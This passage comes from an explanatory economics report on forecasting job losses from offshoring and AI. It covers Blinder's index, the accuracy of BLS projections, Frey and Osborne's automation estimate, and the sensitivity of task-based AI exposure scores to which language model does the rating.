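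The first effect can outweigh the other two, but it is small when little work has moved. Better communications save a firm money mainly by lowering the cost of managing work it already does abroad. The firm saves hardly anything on the next task it moves, because that task was barely worth moving. Workers may therefore lose in the early years of offshoring and gain only later, if at all.

The model assumes full employment, so it can predict changes in wages but not in the number of jobs. Kohler and Wrona (2019), in *Trade in tasks*, built a version with unemployment and less room for displaced workers to move between industries. They found that under some conditions offshoring benefits all workers and also raises employment. Real economies may not meet those conditions, and the measured effects on American workers were mixed.

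Demand can also come from abroad. Richard Baldwin, in VoxEU's *How many jobs are onshorable*, accepted Blinder's numbers but objected to reading them as a one-way flow of jobs to low-wage countries. Between 1980 and 2003, US imports of computing and business services grew, but so did exports, and the country ran a surplus. Baldwin compared this with the French car industry in the 1960s, which faced cheaper German labour. When trade opened up, some French firms struggled and others thrived, because customers cared about the particular car as well as its price.

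### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to combine the two mechanisms. A firm has 100 workers in one US city, each doing an equal share of the tasks. The foreign wage is 0.4 of the home wage, and the coordination multiples are spread evenly from 1 to 4. The example also makes some simplifying assumptions:

- labour is the firm's only cost, and wages do not change;
- the firm passes all its savings on to customers through lower prices;
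- the elasticity of demand is the same at every price;
- moving a task costs nothing beyond the coordination multiple.

A task moves if its multiple is below 2.5, which is true of half the tasks. Their multiples average 1.75, so each costs 1.75 × 0.4 = 0.70 of what it did at home. The cost of a unit of output falls to

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85.

With an elasticity of 1, sales rise by about 18% (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18). The firm needs half as much US labour per unit, so it has about 59 US jobs (50 × 1.18). The extra demand has replaced about 9 of the 50 jobs that moved abroad.

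Now suppose the firm can also use a cheaper US location, where workers are just as productive, earn 0.75 of the original wage and add no coordination costs. The 29% of tasks with a multiple below 1.875 go abroad, and the other 71% go to the cheaper US location. Unit cost falls further, to about 0.70, and sales rise by 43%. The firm ends up with about 101 US jobs, slightly more than it started with.

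| Options open to the firm | Demand elasticity | Tasks moved abroad | Unit cost | US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original city only | Any | 0% | 1.00 | 100 |
| Original city or abroad | 1 | 50% | 0.85 | 59 |
| Original city, cheaper US location or abroad | 1 | 29% | 0.70 | 101 |
| Original city, cheaper US location or abroad | 0.5 | 29% | 0.70 | 85 |

The cheaper location keeps more tasks in the United States, which alone would raise the number of US jobs from 59 to about 83. It also lowers prices further, and the extra sales add the other 18 jobs.

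The firm now has 101 US jobs, but they are all in the cheaper location, and the original city has lost all 100 of its jobs. The new jobs pay a quarter less, so the firm's total US wage bill has fallen by 24%. A national count of jobs in the occupation would barely change.

The result depends heavily on how customers respond. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 20% and about 85 US jobs remain. Keeping all 100 jobs requires an elasticity of about 0.96 if the firm can use the cheaper US location, and about 4.3 if it can't.

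It is also generous to assume that the firm passes all its savings on to customers through lower prices. If it kept all the savings as profit, sales would not rise, and it would have 71 US jobs with the cheaper location or 50 without it. If it passed on half the savings, the price would fall by about 15% instead of 30%, and the firm would have about 83 US jobs with the cheaper location and an elasticity of 1. The price and the number of jobs would be the same if the firm passed on all the savings but labour was only half of its costs.

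The right elasticity also depends on whether the question is about a single firm or a whole industry. A firm that cuts its prices can take customers from its rivals, so its sales may rise a lot, but some of the jobs it adds are jobs its rivals lose. If every insurer moves its bookkeeping abroad and cuts its premiums, no insurer gains much on the others, and jobs across the industry depend on how much more insurance people buy. They probably wouldn't buy much more, because bookkeeping is a small part of the price of a policy.

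## How well other occupational forecasts have done

Blinder's index was a poor guide to which occupations would grow, but it is unclear how much better anyone could have done. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published forecasts for individual occupations since 1946, so its record gives some idea of how accurate such forecasts can be.

### Eighty years of the Occupational Outlook

The Bureau first published its Occupational Outlook to help veterans of the Second World War choose careers. It often gave its forecasts in words instead of numbers. In the 1940s it expected the number of telegraph operators to fall too gradually to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs. In 1963 it expected airline employment to grow more slowly because supersonic aircraft would let airlines carry more traffic with fewer additional planes and workers.

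The economist Maxim Massenkoff collected these outlooks for his paper *How predictable is job destruction?* (2025). According to Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?*, he used a large language model to help turn the text into data. He compared the forecasts made between the 1940s and the 1990s with later employment.

The forecasts separated faster-growing occupations from slower-growing ones. NPR's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026) reports that the third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57% over two decades, or about 2.3% a year, while the third with the worst grew by 12%, or about 0.6% a year. Even the bottom third grew on average, so a poor outlook usually meant slow growth rather than a disappearing occupation.

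But Massenkoff also found that the forecasts were "not that much better" than a naive forecast based on the previous decade's growth. He concluded that jobs have historically disappeared over decades, not years, so extending the trend has a good chance of being right. Anthropic draws the same lesson in its paper on AI and the labour market, but Massenkoff co-wrote that paper and it cites his earlier one, so it is not independent evidence.

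### What it means to beat a naive benchmark

The Bureau now forecasts growth in each industry and then estimates how the mix of occupations within the industry will change. Its analysts adjust the results for new technology and other developments that do not appear in past data. To test whether this work makes the projections more accurate, the Bureau compares them with those of a simple model that anyone could have used at the time.

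The choice of benchmark matters a great deal. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) examined projections that the Bureau of Labor Statistics made in 1988 for the year 2000. One of its benchmarks was a naive forecast in the sense used here, which assumed that the change between 1976 and 1988 would repeat itself over the next 12 years. The Bureau's recent evaluations of its occupational projections use a benchmark that is easier to beat. According to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, this benchmark assumes that each occupation keeps the same share of total employment, so all occupations grow at the same rate. A forecaster who beats it has shown some ability to tell which occupations will gain or lose share, but may have done so only by assuming that past growth would continue.

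The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2004–14 and the equivalent pages for 2008–18, 2012–22 and 2014–24. The error is the sum of the gaps between each detailed occupation's projected and actual share of employment.

| Period | Correct on growth or decline | Correct on which would outgrow the economy | Error, Bureau | Error, constant shares | Occupations where the Bureau was closer |
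|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 82% | 58% | 13.6 | 15.6 | 439 of 759 |
| 2008–18 | 78% | 52% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 413 of 737 |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 67% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 432 of 748 |
| 2014–24 | 86% | Not given | 19.6 | 21.1 | 475 of 820 |

The Bureau's projections were more accurate every time, but only slightly. A misplaced job counts twice in the error, once in the occupation that has too many jobs and once in the occupation that has too few. The constant-share error of 15.6 for 2004–14 therefore means the equivalent of about 7.8% of jobs shifted between occupations over the decade. The Bureau's projections had 6.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation, so they anticipated only about an eighth of the shift.

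The high scores for growth or decline are less impressive than they look, because most occupations grow. Of the 22 major occupational groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so a forecast of growth for every group would have been right for 82% of them. The first two percentages in the growth-or-decline column are for individual occupations, and the last two are for groups. Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy is harder, and the Bureau's forecasts for 2008–18 did little better than chance.

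The Bureau has also tended to underestimate change. Veneri (1997) found that its projections for 1995 correctly predicted the direction of change for all nine major occupational groups but were "too conservative".

The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) compared projections with actual growth between 2014 and 2024 for 647 occupations in 36 states. The correlation was 0.23 for the Bureau's national projections and 0.27 for the states' own projections. The national projections accounted for about 5% of the variation in growth. They missed by an average of 28 percentage points, while the average occupation grew by 8.3%.

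In this test, unlike Massenkoff's, the naive forecast was almost useless. Growth between 2009 and 2014 had a correlation of only 0.04 with growth over the next ten years, and the forecast missed by 35 points on average. Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Massenkoff used a decade of past growth, while the Cleveland Fed used five years of recovery from a deep recession. The Cleveland Fed's figures for single occupations in single states also contain a lot of sampling error. If a survey counts too many paralegals in Ohio in 2014, growth before that year looks too high and growth after it looks too low, which lowers the correlation.

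The naive forecast's average growth rate of 8.7% was still the closest of the three to the actual 8.3%. A forecast can therefore get average growth nearly right without being useful for predicting which occupations will grow.

### Blinder's index and the Bureau's projections

Blinder's index had almost no correlation with the Bureau's projections for 2004 to 2014, and he took this as a reason for caution about the projections. He was right that they were unreliable, but they beat the constant-share benchmark over that decade, so they contained some information about which occupations would grow. Ozimek tested the index and found no detectable relation to growth.

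That test was large enough to detect a correlation as strong as the Bureau's. With 414 equally weighted occupations, a correlation above about 0.1 is normally statistically significant, and the Bureau's projections reached 0.23 even in the Cleveland Fed's noisy state data for a later decade. The mismatch Blinder noticed was therefore a better reason to be cautious about using his index as a forecast.

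Blinder also made a narrower suggestion, that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected. A proper test would compare his scores with the Bureau's projection errors instead of with growth itself. Michael Handel's 2022 study for the Bureau gives projected and actual growth between 2008 and 2018 for a few of these occupations.

| Occupation | Blinder's score | Projected growth | Actual growth |
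|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 100 | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | 95 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Customer service representatives | Split between four categories | +17.7% | +32.0% |

Blinder's scores gave good reason to be more pessimistic than the Bureau about programmers and telemarketers. The Bureau has since attributed the continuing decline in programmers mostly to offshoring, although changes in job titles also affect the count. Telemarketing employment also fell, as Blinder's score suggested, but the Bureau attributed this mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID rather than offshoring. Customer service employment beat the Bureau's projection by 14 points. Three occupations are too few to show whether Blinder's scores would have improved the Bureau's projections.

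### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In the 2010s, public concern moved from offshoring to robots and AI. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, gave the best-known estimate, that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne reached this figure in four steps.

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as either automatable or not, using O*NET's descriptions of the tasks.
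2. They chose nine O*NET measures of abilities that they thought machines lacked, covering perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence.
3. They trained an algorithm to predict the 70 labels from the nine measures, and used it to give 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They counted the jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

The probability of 0.99 for telemarketers means that telemarketing closely resembles the occupations that the researchers had labelled automatable, not that a telemarketer has a 99% chance of losing the job. Both this method and Blinder's relied on personal judgment, O*NET and a cut-off, and neither estimated what firms would save or how customers would respond.

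Frey and Osborne were also vague about timing, writing of an unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two. Other writers have since made the claim more definite. Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, summarises Frey and Osborne's conclusion as the possible loss of almost half of American jobs to AI and robots over the two decades from 2010. As with Blinder's index, a statement about what technology might make possible became a forecast with dates.

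### What happened to the jobs at risk

In his 2022 study, Handel first asked how often occupations shrink as fast as Frey and Osborne's 47% figure seemed to imply. Between 1999 and 2018, 101 of 669 occupations shrank by at least 25% per decade, a rate that leaves an occupation 44% smaller after two decades. These occupations held 9% of jobs in 1999, so a 47% share would be about five times as large. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10% per decade. This comparison is a useful check on the popular reading of the 47% figure, but Frey and Osborne did not say that every high-risk job would disappear.

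Handel then listed 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for all jobs and a Bureau projection of 7.8%. He split them into occupations that earlier computing had probably not affected, such as truck drivers and cleaners, and those it had already affected, such as cashiers and programmers. Employment grew by 13.9% in the first group and 2.7% in the second.

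The Bureau's projection for the whole list was almost perfect only because large errors cancelled out. The Bureau expected the number of people who move freight and stock by hand to fall by 0.8%, but the number rose by 27.5%, perhaps because of online shopping. It expected the number of ticket agents to rise by 8.1%, but the number fell by 20.5%. The number of maids and housekeepers barely changed, even though robot vacuum cleaners had been available for 16 years.

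Handel's results are good evidence that these jobs were not already disappearing, but weaker evidence about the predictions, because half of the decade had passed before Frey and Osborne published their scores. He also cites the Bureau's projections to 2029, which show the 27 occupations growing slowly rather than collapsing, but these are forecasts too.

Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez studied a wider set of jobs for the OECD in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). They followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using estimates of automation risk based on a survey of workers' tasks. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. But it rose in every country, and it rose faster in countries that started with more automation risk. The scores helped somewhat to rank occupations, but they did not predict a fall in employment.

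Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's own scores with US employment between 2019 and 2024.

| Probability of automation | Occupations | Average change in employment | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | 11 |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 |

The gap of about 11 points between the high- and low-risk groups looks like a modest success for the scores, and removing one outlier from each group leaves it about the same. The averages give every occupation equal weight, so fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%, count as much as customer service representatives. The high-risk average falls to about −6% without fashion models, and the low-risk average falls to about 5% without a dental specialty that grew by 55%.

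The scores did less well on individual occupations. A forecast that every high-risk occupation would shrink and every low-risk one would grow would have been right in 29 of 52 cases, or 56%. The 70 occupations also do not represent the 702 that Frey and Osborne scored, because Broady and her colleagues took them from lists of the jobs with the highest and lowest scores on a separate measure of AI use. The pandemic affected employment as well, and the comparison has no naive benchmark.

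### What a fair test requires

A forecast needs a stated outcome and a date to be testable. "At risk of automation" has neither, so a defender can always reply that the jobs have changed in some other way or that the losses are still to come. A radiology paper that Handel quotes was specific enough to be proved wrong. It warned that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology" and predicted that machine learning would become a powerful force in the field in five to ten years, which Handel takes to mean 2021 to 2026. In 2019, the United States still had slightly more radiologists treating patients than in 2016.

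Researchers also have to test a score against the outcome they want to predict. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) point out in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* that earlier studies of automation risk relied on employment and wages, which do not directly show who became unemployed. They instead used monthly records from state unemployment insurance offices. An occupation can shrink without layoffs if employers stop replacing people who retire, so a score that predicts employment well might still predict unemployment badly.

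Comparing a score with a naive benchmark, such as a continuation of the past trend, shows whether the score adds anything to what people already knew. Telemarketing employment fell by 51% between 2008 and 2018 and by another 51% between 2019 and 2024. Frey and Osborne's score of 0.99 for telemarketers fits the later decline, but extending the earlier trend would also have predicted it. A score deserves credit when it predicts a change in the trend. Suppose two occupations have both been growing by 10% a decade. If the exposed one then slows to 4% while the other keeps its pace, the score has added information that the past trend did not contain. The score would have added nothing if the exposed occupation had been growing by 4% all along.

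One benchmark may not be enough to judge a forecast, since the naive forecast did well in Massenkoff's data and badly in the Cleveland Fed's. Trends are also least useful when something new happens. The Bureau assumes that technology will keep changing at its past pace, so if AI had an abrupt effect, both the Bureau's projections and the naive forecast would probably be wrong. An exposure score could be most useful then, but there are few chances to test it in ordinary decades.

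Finally, researchers must fix the scores before they know the outcome. Otherwise they may unintentionally give high scores to occupations that are already shrinking. Blinder's index meets this condition because he published every score in 2007. Researchers should also fix the rules for matching occupations and measuring success in advance. The Cleveland Fed notes that the Bureau's 86% for 2014–24 is higher than earlier results partly because the Bureau changed how it handles revised occupation codes, so the rise from 77% is not evidence that its forecasts improved.

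## How AI exposure scores are built from tasks

Most AI exposure scores rate the abilities a job requires or the tasks it involves, then combine those ratings into a score for the occupation. Frey and Osborne instead labelled whole occupations as automatable or not. Much of the later work builds on three capability-based scores, by Edward Felten and colleagues, by Michael Webb, and by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. All three use O*NET and describe AI as it stood in early 2023 or before. Researchers have since revised both the ratings and how they combine them.

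### Three ways to match AI with work

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked people recruited online how closely each of about ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ratings. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on the ones that matter most to the job. The ratings measure whether AI is relevant to an ability, not whether AI could replace someone who uses that ability.

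Webb scored tasks by comparing their O*NET descriptions with the titles of AI patents. A task scores highly if its verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", are common in those titles. This avoids asking anyone to guess what AI can do, but a patent doesn't show that an invention worked well or that firms bought it.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a more concrete question about each task. Could someone with access to a large language model do it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality? Each task gets one of three scores:

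- 1 if the language model alone could save that much time;
- 0.5 if it would also take extra software built on the model, including tools that handle images;
- 0 if even that would not save enough time.

They called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and set it fairly high because they expected the real savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks in O*NET. The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed language-model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the technology but not most of the occupations, and they mainly rated O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, which different occupations share. One activity, "execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations, so a single rating can't be right for both. Blinder had given up on an O*NET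 formula for much the same reason.

### From task scores to a headline number

An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores,

*E* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where *s* is a task's score and the weights *w* add up to 1. O*NET labels some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight. Suppose an occupation has four core tasks scored 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and two supplemental tasks scored 1. Its score is 0.4 with double weights for core tasks and 0.5 with equal weights.

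Neither version measures how long each task takes. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that ignoring the importance of tasks gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, but using O*NET's importance ratings made little difference overall. *Who Counts as Exposed?* uses estimates of the share of working time each task takes.

A bigger choice is how much weight to give software that nobody has built yet. Eloundou and colleagues gave it half weight, and also reported results with none and with full weight. In the 2024 journal version of *GPTs are GPTs*, about 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks exposed to a language model with a simple interface. That share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

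*Who Counts as Exposed?* recalculated the number of US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5, using the 2023 ratings by GPT-4 and its own new ratings by seven language models.

| Credit for exposure that needs extra software or image tools | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings (millions) | Workers above 0.5, new ratings (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
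| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 ratings, the total is more than 13 times as high when tasks that need extra software or image tools get full credit as when they get none. With the new ratings, it is 3.5 times as high, because the new models put far fewer tasks in that category.

### Revisions since 2023

Lund and colleagues sort recent work on the limits of the 2023 scores into five groups: measures that track AI's progress, combinations of several models, changes to the task framework, measures centred on workers, and data on adoption and use. For several of the new scores, raters also answer a different question.

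The 2023 ratings assumed the language models then available through ChatGPT. *Who Counts as Exposed?* assumes a 2026 chatbot that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software. Each of its seven models reads recent news and research about the task, divides the task into two to five parts, and bases its rating on the part that takes most of the time. The researchers also adjusted one version to match records of Claude use. In that version, the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86, while general pediatricians drop from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21.

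The average occupation's score fell from 0.345 to 0.297 before the adjustment for Claude use, even though AI had improved a great deal since 2023. Much of the drop is due to the rating method. The average task scored 0.35 in the 2023 ratings and 0.31 when the seven models rated tasks with the extra material and instructions. When the same models rated the tasks without them, the average was 0.47. A change in scores over time may therefore reflect the instructions given to the rater rather than a change in AI.

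*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores tasks by how easily a developer could train AI to do them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward for doing it well. Much recent progress in AI has come from this method, and the scores are meant to anticipate future progress. The 44% of tasks that need a physical body score 0. A language model rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight questions, such as whether someone can check the result and whether software can simulate the setting. If the average rating is *S*, the task's score is 100 × (*S* − 1)/9, so an average of 7 gives 67.

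Data entry keyers score highest on this index, at 76, and they also ranked highest on Blinder's. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score much higher than on the 2023 measure, because their work involves monitoring equipment and has results that are easy to check. Musicians and chief executives score lower than on the 2023 measure.

For its 2025 score, the International Labour Organization asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks from a Polish list of nearly 30,000, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on them to predict scores for the other tasks. Asking workers responds to Eloundou and colleagues' concern that their own raters did not know the jobs, although workers may know less about AI.

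### Two jobs with the same average

Consider two jobs, each with ten tasks that take equal time. In the *even job*, every task scores 0.5. In the *split job*, five tasks score 1 and five score 0. Both jobs average 0.5, but they are very different under Eloundou and colleagues' definitions.

| | Even job | Split job |
|---|---|---|
| Score with half credit for extra software | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with no credit | 0 | 0.5 |
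| Score with full credit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Time saved now, if AI exactly halves each exposed task | 0% | 25% |
| Time saved once the extra software exists | 50% | 25% |

A score of 0.5 does not mean that AI could do half the job. A job split between exposed and unexposed tasks can get the same score as one whose tasks are all partly exposed. The split job changes sooner, but AI could eventually save twice as much time in the other.

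The difference may be larger if AI takes over whole tasks. Suppose AI does all five exposed tasks in the split job as well as a person would. The worker can then spend twice as long on each of the other five. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can spoil the result. If doubling the time on a task improves its quality by 10%, the quality of the result rises by 61%, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. If the qualities of ten equal tasks were added instead, the gain would be 5%.

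The same multiplication can discourage adoption in the even job. If software speeds up all ten tasks but lowers the quality of each by 5%, the overall quality falls by about 40%, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The firm might reasonably wait for better software. Gans and Goldfarb also show that automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others, so a firm may adopt AI for several tasks at once even if the technology improves gradually. They conclude that scores based on simple averages will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. In their model, workers' pay can also rise after partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. The number of workers the firm then needs still depends on demand.

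*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) describes related work by Hampole and colleagues, in which workers can move their effort from more exposed tasks to less exposed ones. Workers can do this in the split job but not in the even job, where every task is equally exposed. The same average exposure may therefore reduce demand for workers less if it is concentrated in a few tasks.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of the tasks also matters. If the split job's five exposed tasks come one after another, AI can do them all before a person checks the result. If they alternate with the other five, a person may have to check AI's work after each exposed task.

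### The expertise left in the job

The split job's future also depends on which five tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, two occupations with many routine tasks that computers could do. Computers mostly took over the accounting clerks' simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. They took over inventory clerks' work that needed more training, such as checking prices, and left counting and stocking.

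| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks (millions) | 1.62 | 1.11 |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks (millions) | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to how many people could do the remaining work. Fewer people were qualified for the accounting jobs once they became more demanding, so employment fell and pay rose. The inventory jobs became simpler and more people could do them, which raised employment and lowered pay.

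These two occupations alone would be weak evidence. The economists acknowledge that employers may have needed no more bookkeeping, and the growth of warehouses and online shopping could explain much of the rise in inventory clerks. But they found the same pattern across 303 occupations, using a measure of expertise based on how rare and specialised the words in each task description are. They also found that occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, so the number of tasks AI takes over still matters. Autor writes in his lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026), that automation exposure is "not a sufficient statistic", meaning it leaves out information needed to predict the outcome.

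Firms can also change what a job includes. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could have its radiologists both consult with other doctors and oversee the AI, or it could hire a separate specialist to oversee the AI. An exposure score assumes that the rest of the old job stays the same. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows that wage studies making this assumption can get even the direction of AI's effect wrong.

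### How far the rater changes the score

Eloundou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same label to 65.6% of tasks. Their averages imply that the humans gave 15% of tasks a score of 1, 32% a score of 0.5 and 53% a score of 0, while GPT-4 gave 14%, 42% and 44%. With those proportions, random labels would match about 39% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.656 − 0.389)/(1 − 0.389), or about 0.44, the same as for Blinder and the human resources professional.

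The two sets of ratings agreed least about what a language model could do alone. They matched on 81% of tasks, but about 75% would match by chance because both sets rated most tasks "no". The correlation between them was only 0.22.

Exposure scores also depend on which language model rates the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models rate the same tasks using Eloundou and colleagues' instructions. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, and some pairs of models gave the same label to only 57% of tasks. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed.

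Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations. The researchers combined these ratings with survey answers from 5,784 British workers about how important each activity was in their job. The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The rankings varied much less between models, with pairwise correlations from 0.74 to 0.92.

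Henseke and colleagues also varied one part of the process at a time and measured how much the ranking of activities changed. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking stayed the same.

| What differed between the ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 0.89–0.96 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Version of the model, same company | 0.75 (Google), 0.84 (OpenAI) |
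| Company | 0.76 |

Switching between versions of Google's model therefore changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. Averaging the scores from all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. But averaging cannot remove errors that the models share, and they may all have learned from the same articles about which jobs AI will affect.

According to Northwestern's account of the study by Yin and colleagues, the models' rankings "barely correlate", which seems to contradict the British result. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Henseke and colleagues asked for the probability of each level of exposure, while Eloundou and colleagues' instructions call for a single label. When Henseke's team tried the single-label version, the ratings had an agreement of only 0.57 with the same model's probability-based ratings, lower than the agreement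 between any two of the nine models.

Prompt text unrelated to the tasks can also change the ratings. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) uses a language model to rate how far workers could delegate each task to an AI agent. The average rating was 1.33 when the model received a neutral one-line introduction. It rose to 1.64 with the software's default introduction, which described the model as a coding agent with tools.

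The best evidence that scores are stable across models comes from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who found correlations of about 0.97 between the occupation scores from three models. Part of that agreement comes from the many physical tasks that score 0, but even the scores for individual tasks had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, and detailed instructions probably contribute to the agreement.

### AI exposure or office work?

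Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares the three older scores across 773 occupations, along with O*NET-style measures of how cognitive or manual each job is.

| Correlation with | Felten and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 | Not given |
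| Felten and colleagues' score | – | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Rai concludes that the scores by Felten and colleagues and by Eloundou and colleagues mostly measure how cognitive a job is. The separate AI applications in Felten's score add little information, because a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among them. In both scores, more exposed occupations pay better, but Rai finds that among occupations with similar cognitive content, the more exposed ones pay less.

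Some of this overlap is expected. Language models process text, so a good measure of what they can do should score editors higher than roofers. Felten's score also comes from the same kind of O*NET ability ratings as Rai's measures, which raises the correlation. A correlation of 0.70 means that cognitive ability accounts for only about half of the variation in Eloundou's score. Webb's score avoids this overlap, but it has almost no correlation with the other two, and Rai notes that nobody has shown that it measures AI exposure any better.

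The critique matters most for employment studies, because differences between office and manual work could confound their results. A fall in construction, for instance, could look like an effect of AI. Henseke and colleagues cite research by Lambert and Schindler showing that occupations exposed to language models overlap with those that can be done remotely. Blinder's offshorability index predicted where home working would grow, so occupations with high AI scores will often be offshorable too. A study that finds job losses in these occupations has to rule out offshoring as well as other causes.

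Defenders of exposure scores can reply that the scores agree well on the broad ranking of jobs. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that measures from several studies converge on high-wage occupations. All nine of Henseke's models rank physical strength and stamina at the bottom of the 44 activities and reading and writing long documents near the top. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, reports consistent findings across five exposure measures.

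AI exposure indexes do agree overall, but much of the agreement comes from the easy distinction between desk work and physical work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index has a correlation of 0.91 with Eloundou's GPT-4 score across all tasks. Without the physical tasks, the correlation is 0.38, and with Eloundou's human ratings it is −0.10. The two indexes are designed to measure different things, so these low correlations don't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. But a high overall correlation is little help in deciding whether editors are more exposed than payroll clerks. In Henseke's data, media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th among 78 occupations, depending on the model.

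### The same choices Blinder made

| Choice | Blinder's index | Capability-based AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the judgments | One economist and an assistant | Mostly language models, sometimes annotators or workers |
| What they rate | Whole occupations | Tasks or abilities |
| Where the job descriptions come from | O*NET | Usually O*NET |
| What happens to job content | It stays fixed | It stays fixed |
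| How future technology counts | Steady improvement over a decade or two | Often half credit for software nobody has built |
| Where the cut-off lies | 51, 37 or 26 out of 100 | Often 0.5 out of 1 |

The newer methods improve on Blinder's in some respects. Researchers can publish their instructions, run them again on a different model and see which task scores change. That was impossible with Blinder's personal judgments. Henseke and colleagues also let the score vary between workers with the same job title, which Blinder's index could not do. But their list of activities covers only about a third of working hours, so they have to assume the rest of the job is similar.

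Scoring tasks by written instructions still requires judgment. Eloundou and colleagues' score of 0.5 for a task that needs extra software is as much a convention as Blinder's 68 for a standard manufacturing job, and it affects both the totals and the ranking. The 2023 ranking of occupations correlates with the version in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that allows for Claude use at 0.92 if tasks that need extra software get half credit, and at 0.54 if they get none.

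Blinder's totals of 22% to 29% reflect only one person's ranking, while Henseke's range of 0.1% to 38% reflects nine raters. Blinder's narrower range therefore doesn't show that the AI scores are less precise.

A cut-off also turns small changes in scores into large changes in the headline figure. When Henseke and colleagues raised the time saving that counts as exposure from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, although the ranking of workers hardly changed. Such shares are easy to confuse with averages. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin for IZA World of Labor, gives the share of occupations with high exposure as 14% to 51%. In her study, those figures are the average exposure, and Northwestern reports that 3% to 51% of occupations are at high risk.

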